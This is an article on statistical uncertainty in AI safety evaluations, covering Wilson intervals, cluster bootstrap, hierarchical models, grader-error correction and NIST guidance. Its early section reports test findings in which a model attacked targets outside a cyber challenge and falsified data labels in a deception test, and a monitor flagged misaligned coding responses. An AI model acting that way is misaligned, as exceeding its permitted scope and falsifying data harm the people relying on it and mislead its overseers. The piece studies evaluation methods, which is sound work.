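Outside testers' results often appear as raw counts, which are more useful. The Astra card includes a UK AI Security Institute test that gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Readers can calculate Wilson intervals of 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4% from those counts. To allow for clustering, they would also need the number of different challenges the samples came from, which the card's summary omits.

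Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The Wilson interval is 0.11% to 0.27%, but it applies only to that task. Another 10,000 runs of the same task would not measure how often Astra falsifies data in other tasks.

| Test | Prompts or scenarios | Runs of each | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
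| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Margin, no formula |
| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | 61 | 10 | None |
| Influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 | 2 | 8 per difficulty level | None |
| Harmful requests, o3-mini | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Attacks outside the challenge, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Counts only |
| Falsified data labels, GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 10,000 | Counts only |

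*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices are common at the other companies. They also judged that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors about model comparisons and about test material that leaked into training data.

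### OpenAI's bootstrap

In another part of the o3-mini card, on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI was unusually explicit about its intervals. They apply to pass@1, the average share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. OpenAI computed them with the bootstrap, treating the set of problems as fixed and resampling only the attempts.

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems ten times. For every problem, a computer draws ten results at random, with replacement, from the ten observed. It averages the results over all the problems, then repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those averages. Because every repetition uses the same 100 problems, the interval reflects only the within-prompt variance and describes the fixed-set rate.

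OpenAI warned that this method can understate the uncertainty for very small datasets, because it leaves out some of the variation between problems. A larger dataset reduces the missing uncertainty in percentage points, but the interval is still too narrow for the general rate by the same factor. For GPT-4.1 in the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, that factor was more than four.

OpenAI also warns about problems with pass rates near 0% or 100% and few attempts. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will pass all four of its attempts 81% of the time. Resampling four passes can only produce four passes, so the problem adds nothing to the width of the interval, even though its result varies between runs. More generally, with R attempts per problem, the bootstrap captures on average only (R − 1)/R of the variance between runs, which is three-quarters with four attempts, half with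 two and none with one.

These weaknesses would matter more in a refusal table, where most prompts get the same label nearly every time. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with twenty runs each, OpenAI's method would give a margin of about 0.2 points, and pooling all the runs would give 0.3. Both are far below the correct margin for the general rate. Two developers could therefore print different margins for identical data, and either margin would badly mislead a reader who applied it to new requests.

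OpenAI's explanation covers only the capability tests in the o3-mini card, not the refusal scores. The intervals in Astra's jailbreak table may come from the same bootstrap or from another formula. If OpenAI held the prompts fixed there too, we can infer little from the intervals about how Astra would handle untried jailbreaks.

### Strauss and O'Reilly's criticism

In October 2024, the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly criticised AI companies for reporting single scores without intervals. They found this especially alarming in tests for extreme and unlikely risks, such as a model gaining autonomy. They asked the statistician Andrew Gelman why companies left intervals out, and his reply appears in a follow-up post, *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025).

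Gelman said he had no answer because he didn't know enough about how companies evaluate language models, though he imagined they did report uncertainty in some settings. His general advice was to repeat a computation from different starting points. He regards the resulting spread as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the computation. The spread can miss other uncertainty entirely. For instance, fitting a straight line by least squares gives the same line from every starting point, even when the data are too few to estimate its slope precisely. Rerunning a safety test has the same limitation if the model fails the same prompts every time.

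Gelman said that going further requires a model of how the data were collected. The model can be explicit, as in a Bayesian analysis, or implicit, as when researchers repeat the computation on resampled datasets. For a safety test, this requires deciding what population the prompts are a sample of. A developer can avoid that decision by treating the prompts as fixed.

Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, gave a more direct answer in a comment on Gelman's blog, blaming the omission on "bad historical convention and laziness and trying to write for a worldwide audience". He said OpenAI does measure error bars internally, but that people can easily misread them. In his example, a science test has three topics, 150 questions, ten answers to each question and one trained model, so even the sample size is ambiguous.

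The ambiguity can more than triple the margin of error. If the model scores 80%, counting all 1,500 answers as independent gives a margin of 2.0 points. If the ten answers to each question always agree, the correct margin for new questions of the same kind is 6.4 points. Neither margin includes how much the score would vary if OpenAI trained the model again from scratch. That variation matters little when deciding whether to release one particular model, but it matters a lot for a claim about a training method.

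Some of the criticism is out of date. According to the March 2025 post, system cards generally still lacked intervals, but OpenAI had explained its bootstrap six weeks earlier, and by May Anthropic was reporting margins of error beside its harmful-request results. These changes supplied intervals but did not settle which sources of variation the intervals should cover.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

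The best-documented explanation is habit. OpenAI called its attempts-only bootstrap "widely used", and Sanders blamed convention. In the same blog discussion, Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University pointed to a deeper form of this habit. A paper she wrote with Gelman and others criticises the belief in machine learning that accurate prediction on huge datasets means researchers need not consider where the data came from or represent uncertainty formally. Researchers who rank models on a shared benchmark tend to treat it as the thing to be measured. They can easily treat a set of harmful requests the same way, even though a developer wants to know about requests outside the set.

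Convenience probably reinforces the habit, though no developer gives it as a reason. The binomial formula needs only the numbers of successes and trials, which any test produces. Standard software computes the standard error of an average from a column of scores, and it treats the scores as independent unless the user supplies a second column that groups them. The margins for Anthropic's election conversations match what a calculation that assumes independence would give, but they don't show whether anyone chose that method deliberately.

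The omission can be excused in some tables, because one run per prompt is not enough to separate the variance between prompts from the variance within them. This cannot explain the missing margin of error in the malicious coding test, where Anthropic had ten runs of every prompt.

The compute needed for repeat runs is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Opus 5's margin implies about 53,000 responses. If each took the equivalent of a minute on one graphics processor, a second run of the test would need about 900 processor-hours. OpenAI used more than 700,000 such hours searching automatically for jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. Agentic tests take more compute to repeat. In Anthropic's automated attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards, for instance, the attacker can call the tested model up to 400 times in one session.

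New scenarios seem to be harder to produce than new runs. Writing a realistic scenario takes skilled people, while rerunning one mostly takes computing time. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and used six environments, yet it ran one task 10,000 times, plus 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. Testers under time pressure will therefore tend to collect many trials from few scenarios, which is when the pooled formula is least accurate.

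Testers may also have no record of which prompts are related. This is plausible for jailbreaks written by an attacking model, since hundreds of them may be variations on one trick. It is less plausible for translations, and it doesn't apply where the test's design sets the groups. For example, Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, one pair for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task, so Anthropic can group the results by topic.

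Secrecy explains another part of the omission. Developers have good reason to keep harmful prompts private, because publishing them could help attackers or let the prompts leak into training data. But this only prevents outsiders from recalculating a margin of error. The developer can still calculate it, and disclosing the number of prompts would not reveal their content.

Sanders's remark about a worldwide audience is a fair reason to keep the presentation simple, since many readers would struggle with two kinds of variance. It is a weaker reason to omit the details from system cards that run to well over a hundred pages.

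Strauss and O'Reilly suspect that weak incentives are the reason. The follow-up post argues that good testing standards benefit everyone, so no single company has much reason to develop them. It calls for common standards that eventually become compulsory. That may well be right, but the published tables don't show that companies leave out variation to look better. Anthropic printed a 14-point margin beside a poor result on suicide and self-harm. Wide margins can also help a developer, because they make it easier to dismiss a decline. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra's lower score on hateful image requests is not statistically significant.

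### Where leaving it out is reasonable

The narrower interval is appropriate for some purposes. For example, OpenAI checks that Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Those jailbreaks are a complete list of known weaknesses, so it is right to resample only the attempts, provided there are enough attempts.

The same holds for a developer who runs the same test on successive versions of a model. The defence is weaker for comparisons between published cards, because the tests usually change. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those from earlier cards.

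If a test runs each prompt once and the prompts are independent draws, its binomial margin already includes the variance across both prompts and runs. Repeating the computation, as Gelman advises, would show how much of the margin comes from random variation between runs, but it would not uncover any error that the margin leaves out.

OpenAI's deployment simulations come close to this design. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, excluding conversations with images or other media. The new model then wrote a new final response to each conversation, and an automated grader labelled the response. OpenAI compared the results with a similar simulation of GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the violations at least as unevenly between two equally safe models.

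Only two changes were significant at the 0.1 level. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Differences that small would require roughly 100,000 responses per model to reach significance. OpenAI made no correction for multiple comparisons, so if it had tested ten categories, it should have expected about one significant result even if no rate had really changed.

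OpenAI also checked for an error that a larger sample would not remove. It simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. They differed by a median factor of 1.2, which OpenAI considers mostly consistent with chance.

OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work to test Astra. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misalignment, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent, the Wilson interval for Astra's rate runs from 0.045% to 0.088% and already allows for variation between tasks and between runs. But a single employee may have contributed many similar tasks. In that case the interval is too narrow, and OpenAI would have to group the tasks by employee to find out by how much.

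## What should a table report instead?

A developer who has stored each run's label with an identifier for its prompt needs only seconds to compute a margin that accounts for repeated runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, argues that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly. The right tool depends on whether the table describes a particular set of prompts or requests in general. Correcting for the grader's mistakes requires extra data.

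### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap needs the fewest assumptions. For the test with 1,000 prompts and twenty runs of each, the steps are:

1. Group the 20,000 labels by prompt, twenty to a group.
2. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Each time a prompt comes up, include all twenty of its labels.
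4. Compute the harmless response rate in this new dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates are the limits of the 95% interval.

The margin is about ±0.96 points, which is correct for the general rate. OpenAI's bootstrap, which resamples only the attempts, gives about ±0.2. Resampling both the prompts and the runs within each prompt would count the run noise twice, but here that would only raise the margin to ±0.98.

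If the prompts include translations, step 2 should draw original requests and step 3 should include every run of every translation. The tester therefore has to know which prompts belong together, and the groups have to be independent of one another. The method fails when no response is unsafe, because every resampled dataset then has no unsafe responses either and the interval has zero width. In that case, the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit if the tester counts prompts instead of runs.

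*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) followed these steps with 600 prompts, three random seeds and 5,000 repetitions. The paper tested a steering method meant to reduce unsafe output from diffusion models, which write text by filling in or revising many words at once. Without steering, 38.6% of one model's outputs were unsafe, with an interval from 35.7% to 41.5%. Treating all 1,800 outputs as independent would have given a margin of 2.2 points instead of 2.9, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. With steering, the rate fell to 29.4% and the implied correlation rose to about 0.6. A correlation measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same prompts.

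Yusuf and colleagues list the variation between seeds separately. The standard deviation of the three seeds' rates was 1.3 points without steering and 1.7 with it. These figures indicate roughly how much the rate would change if someone reran the whole test once on the same prompts. With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the listed one.

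*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on harmful requests spread over several messages, reports a Wilson interval and the number of conversations for each of five safety tests. That number is between 500 and 1,400 in nearly every case. The paper uses a bootstrap for the average of the five tests, resampling harmful goals together with all their conversations.

One test's 516 conversations seem to come from about 104 goals, each attacked in up to five ways. The Wilson intervals ignore this grouping, but it probably matters little here. For an undefended Llama model, combining the five Wilson margins as if all the conversations were independent gives ± 1.8 points for the average, the same as the clustered bootstrap.

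The intervals also made Ma and colleagues more cautious. On conversations written by human attackers, their best version of Qwen3-8B was safe 75.2% (± 3.6) of the time, compared with 70.9% (± 3.8) for the strongest rival. They say this test does not distinguish the two models. A paired comparison might have, since both were tested on the same conversations.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

The bootstrap gives a margin but doesn't show how much of the variation comes from requests, translations or policy areas. A statistical model can estimate each part. NIST recommends one family of these models in AI 800-3, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version. It is for tests with nested data, such as runs within prompts within subject areas, and for agentic tests that are too expensive to repeat often.

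For harmful requests in several languages, one could write:

logit(pᵢₗ) = μ + αₖ + βₗ + uᵢ + vᵢₗ

Here pᵢₗ is the probability of a safe response to request i in language l. The function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The overall level is μ, αₖ is the adjustment for the request's policy area k, and βₗ is the adjustment for the language.

The other two terms are random draws from separate normal distributions. The first, uᵢ, has variance σᵤ² and makes request i safer or riskier in every language. The second, vᵢₗ, has variance σᵥ² and accounts for whatever is particular to one translation. If σᵤ² is large and σᵥ² is small, translations of a request tend to pass or fail together.

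This is a generalized linear mixed model, which mixes fixed effects (the areas and languages) with random effects (the requests and their translations). A hierarchical Bayesian model can have the same structure, with prior distributions added for μ, the adjustments and the variances.

The general rate is the average of pᵢₗ over the random terms, and it can be far from the rate for a typical request. Suppose μ is 4, σᵤ is 2 and the other terms are zero. A request with uᵢ = 0 gets a safe response 98.2% of the time, but the average over all requests is only 93.2%, because the riskiest requests lower the average more than the safest ones can raise it. Reporting 98.2% as the general rate would understate the model's failure rate by a factor of almost four.

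Models of this kind also help with small groups. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to stabilize the estimate for a task with few questions. Each group's estimate draws on data from the others. Suppose policy areas average 95% safe responses, and the spread between them gives that average the weight of 50 trials. If an area has 15 safe responses out of 20, its estimate is (47.5 + 15)/(50 + 20), or about 89%, instead of the raw 75%.

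Adjusting the estimates is sensible if the areas are broadly similar, but in a safety test it can hide the one area where a model really is much worse. A table should therefore print the raw count beside the adjusted estimate.

The main drawback is that the model's assumptions may not fit the data. In the 1,000-prompt example, 900 prompts are safe in all twenty runs, but a beta distribution with the same mean and variance would predict only about 825. The margin for the average rate would still be about right, but estimates of how many prompts ever fail would be inaccurate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions, which can fit such uneven data better. It also applies its method to prompt templates, to estimate how much a result depends on the template when the tester can do only a few runs.

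Computing time is a smaller drawback. Most of these models have no exact solution, so software draws thousands of plausible sets of values. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of ending evaluations early, used four sequences of 2,000 draws for each of its HiBayES analyses. An ordinary computer can usually handle this, but someone has to choose the priors and check that the model fits.

### Ye's intervals for a fixed set

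If only the prompts in the test matter, the margin for the average rate is 1.96√(W/(NR)). Intervals are harder to construct for other features of the set, such as the share of prompts that fail at least half the time. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals for these features that are valid for any number of prompts and runs.

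Ye's examples count correct answers, but the method works equally well for unsafe responses. For every k from 1 to the number of runs, the tester records the share of prompts with at least k unsafe responses. Each possible distribution of failure chances across the prompts predicts what those shares should be and how much they should vary if someone repeated the test on the same prompts. The method keeps a distribution if every observed share is close enough to its prediction, given that variation. The interval for any feature of the distribution runs from the lowest to the highest value among the distributions kept.

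Wilson's interval applies the same principle to a single rate. Ye's refinement leaves out variation from choosing new prompts. In a distribution fitted to real data with 128 runs per problem, the variance for a fixed set of problems was typically about 6% of the variance for newly drawn problems.

The 95% guarantee holds for all such features at once, including any the tester chooses after seeing the data. In Ye's simulations, the intervals contained the true value every time. An ordinary bootstrap, which treats each problem's observed rate as the true one, had coverage below its target in 41 of 135 settings.

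On real data with up to 128 runs per problem, however, Ye's intervals were wider than those from AMARI, an established method that covers one feature at a time and is only approximately valid. For the general rate, Ye's method needs an extra allowance for the choice of prompts, which makes its intervals about twice as wide as AMARI's.

In the 1,000-prompt example, at least 10% of the prompts can produce an unsafe response, but no method can give a useful upper limit on that share from twenty runs per prompt. A prompt with a 10% chance of an unsafe response on each run will still pass all twenty 12% of the time.

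### Adding the grader's uncertainty

A correction for grading mistakes dates back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. It inverts the formula for the observed unsafe rate:

corrected unsafe rate = (observed unsafe rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled, so the correction has chance error of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this error in the interval. Let u be the corrected unsafe rate, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of truly safe and truly unsafe responses that people have checked. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is:

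[V + (1 − u)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + u² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁]/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

V is the variance of the observed rate. For independent trials it is the binomial variance, and for repeated runs one can use the cluster bootstrap variance. V shrinks as the test grows, but the other two terms shrink only if people check more responses.

The earlier grader, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, reported an unsafe rate of 1.4% in 50,000 responses when the true rate was 0.5%. If testers had estimated its accuracy from 1,000 safe and 200 unsafe responses, the correction would recover the 0.5%, but the margin would grow from 0.10 to 0.79 percentage points, giving an interval from 0% to about 1.3%. Nearly all of the extra width would come from uncertainty about specificity. To reduce the margin to 0.2 points, people would have to check nearly 28,000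 safe responses.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to decide how many more safe and unsafe responses to check. In this example, nearly all the additional checks should be on safe responses. Their estimator stays unbiased even if the share of unsafe responses differs between the checked sample and the test, provided the grader is equally accurate on both.

That condition can be hard to meet when a model rarely fails, because testers may have to collect unsafe examples from a weaker model, whose failures could be easier to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make corrected rates unstable, and that its diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the checked responses and the test. A single correction for a whole table also assumes that the grader is equally accurate for every model.

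### What NIST's draft asks for

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also writing guidance on such tests. It released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to Executive Gov.

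NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. Guidance issued in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still linked to the initial draft.

Neither document is mainly about tables of harmful requests. The NIST draft focuses on measuring capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. Princeton urged NIST in its comment to widen that scope in the final version. NAAIMES excludes refusal testing, even when automated, and leaves out how to interpret results.

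### One row, rewritten

A developer who pooled the runs and followed the style of most system cards would report the result of the 1,000-prompt test as 95.0% (± 0.30%). A more informative row could look like this, with invented values for the grader and version.

| Harmless response rate | Prompts and runs | Margin for this set | Margin for similar prompts | Grader accuracy | Test version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
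| 95.0% | 1,000 prompts, 20 runs each | ± 0.22 | ± 0.96 | Flags 90% of unsafe responses and passes 99% of safe ones; people checked 500 unsafe and 2,000 safe | 2.1, September 2026 |

The margin for this set applies when the developer reruns the test on the same prompts. If the model hasn't changed, two results should differ by more than 0.31 points only about 5% of the time. A fall from 95.0% to 94.5% after further training would therefore be a warning, even though it is well within the ±0.96-point margin that matters for a release decision.

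A reader who knows the number of prompts and runs can calculate both variances from the two margins. The within-prompt variance W is 20,000 × (0.0022/1.96)², or about 0.025, and a similar calculation gives a between-prompt variance B of about 0.023. The reader can then work out that running 5,000 new prompts once each would have given a margin of ± 0.60 for the general rate, with a quarter as many responses.

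Readers can use the grader's accuracy to correct the rate. Here the corrected unsafe rate is (0.05 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 4.5%, so the harmless response rate rises to 95.5%. The margins also rise, to 0.55 percentage points for this set and 1.18 for similar prompts.

The version number shows whether two cards used the same test. With version numbers, readers could have told whether Fable 5's higher claude.ai rate in September involved a new test. A developer should change the number whenever it changes the prompts, grader or system prompt, and should rerun the test on older models in the same table.

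None of these entries gives the margin of error for the difference between two models' rates. To let outsiders calculate it, a developer could publish a separate file that identifies each prompt by an arbitrary number and lists how many of each model's responses to it were safe. Outsiders could then compare the models prompt by prompt without seeing any harmful text. If some prompts are translations or variants of one another, the file should also show which prompts belong to the same group.

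### Clutter, false precision and small tests

Six columns are too many for a table that compares five models on two platforms. The number of prompts, the number of runs and the test version are usually the same for every model, so they can go in the caption. The main table then needs only the rate and the margin for similar prompts, and the rest can go in an appendix.

Any number beside a rate still needs a label. In their main table, Yusuf and colleagues print the standard deviation between seeds as a small subscript and put the confidence intervals in an appendix. Their caption explains the subscript, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the 1.7 beside 29.4% for a margin of error, when the confidence interval extends about 3.1 points each way.

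A more serious objection is that extra numbers can make readers think the developer has measured every source of error. Even the grader correction treats human labels as the truth, although people disagree about what counts as harmful. The remaining error can be large. In one test by Ma and colleagues, the defended Qwen3-8B was safe 99.3% (± 0.4) of the time according to the main grader, while five other graders gave rates from 74.0% to 100%. The model usually scored higher than its rivals whichever grader the researchers used, so the choice of grader affected the rate much more than the ranking.

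A table should report the uncorrected rate and the grader's accuracy side by side, instead of merging them into one corrected figure. A second grader is easy to add, since it can label the same responses. If the two graders' rates are 20 points apart, readers will know that neither margin of error covers the full uncertainty. The developer should also describe what it couldn't measure, such as how the prompts differ from real requests.

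The last objection is that some tests have too few groups for a reliable clustered margin. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items and requires at least 15 human labels before correcting for a grader. Anthropic's sixteen influence-operations scenarios would barely meet the 15-item minimum, and its twelve election scenarios would not. A Bayesian model can always produce an interval, but the width would depend mostly on the prior in a test with only two scenarios, such as Anthropic's influence-campaign test.

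A developer that wants to make a general claim needs to write more scenarios. Until then, it can list the result for each scenario and limit the margin to the scenarios it tested. For example, Anthropic could keep the ± 6% beside Fable 5's 88% on election conversations if it stated that the margin applies only to the twelve scenarios tested. The ± 6% is probably wider than necessary for that narrower claim.
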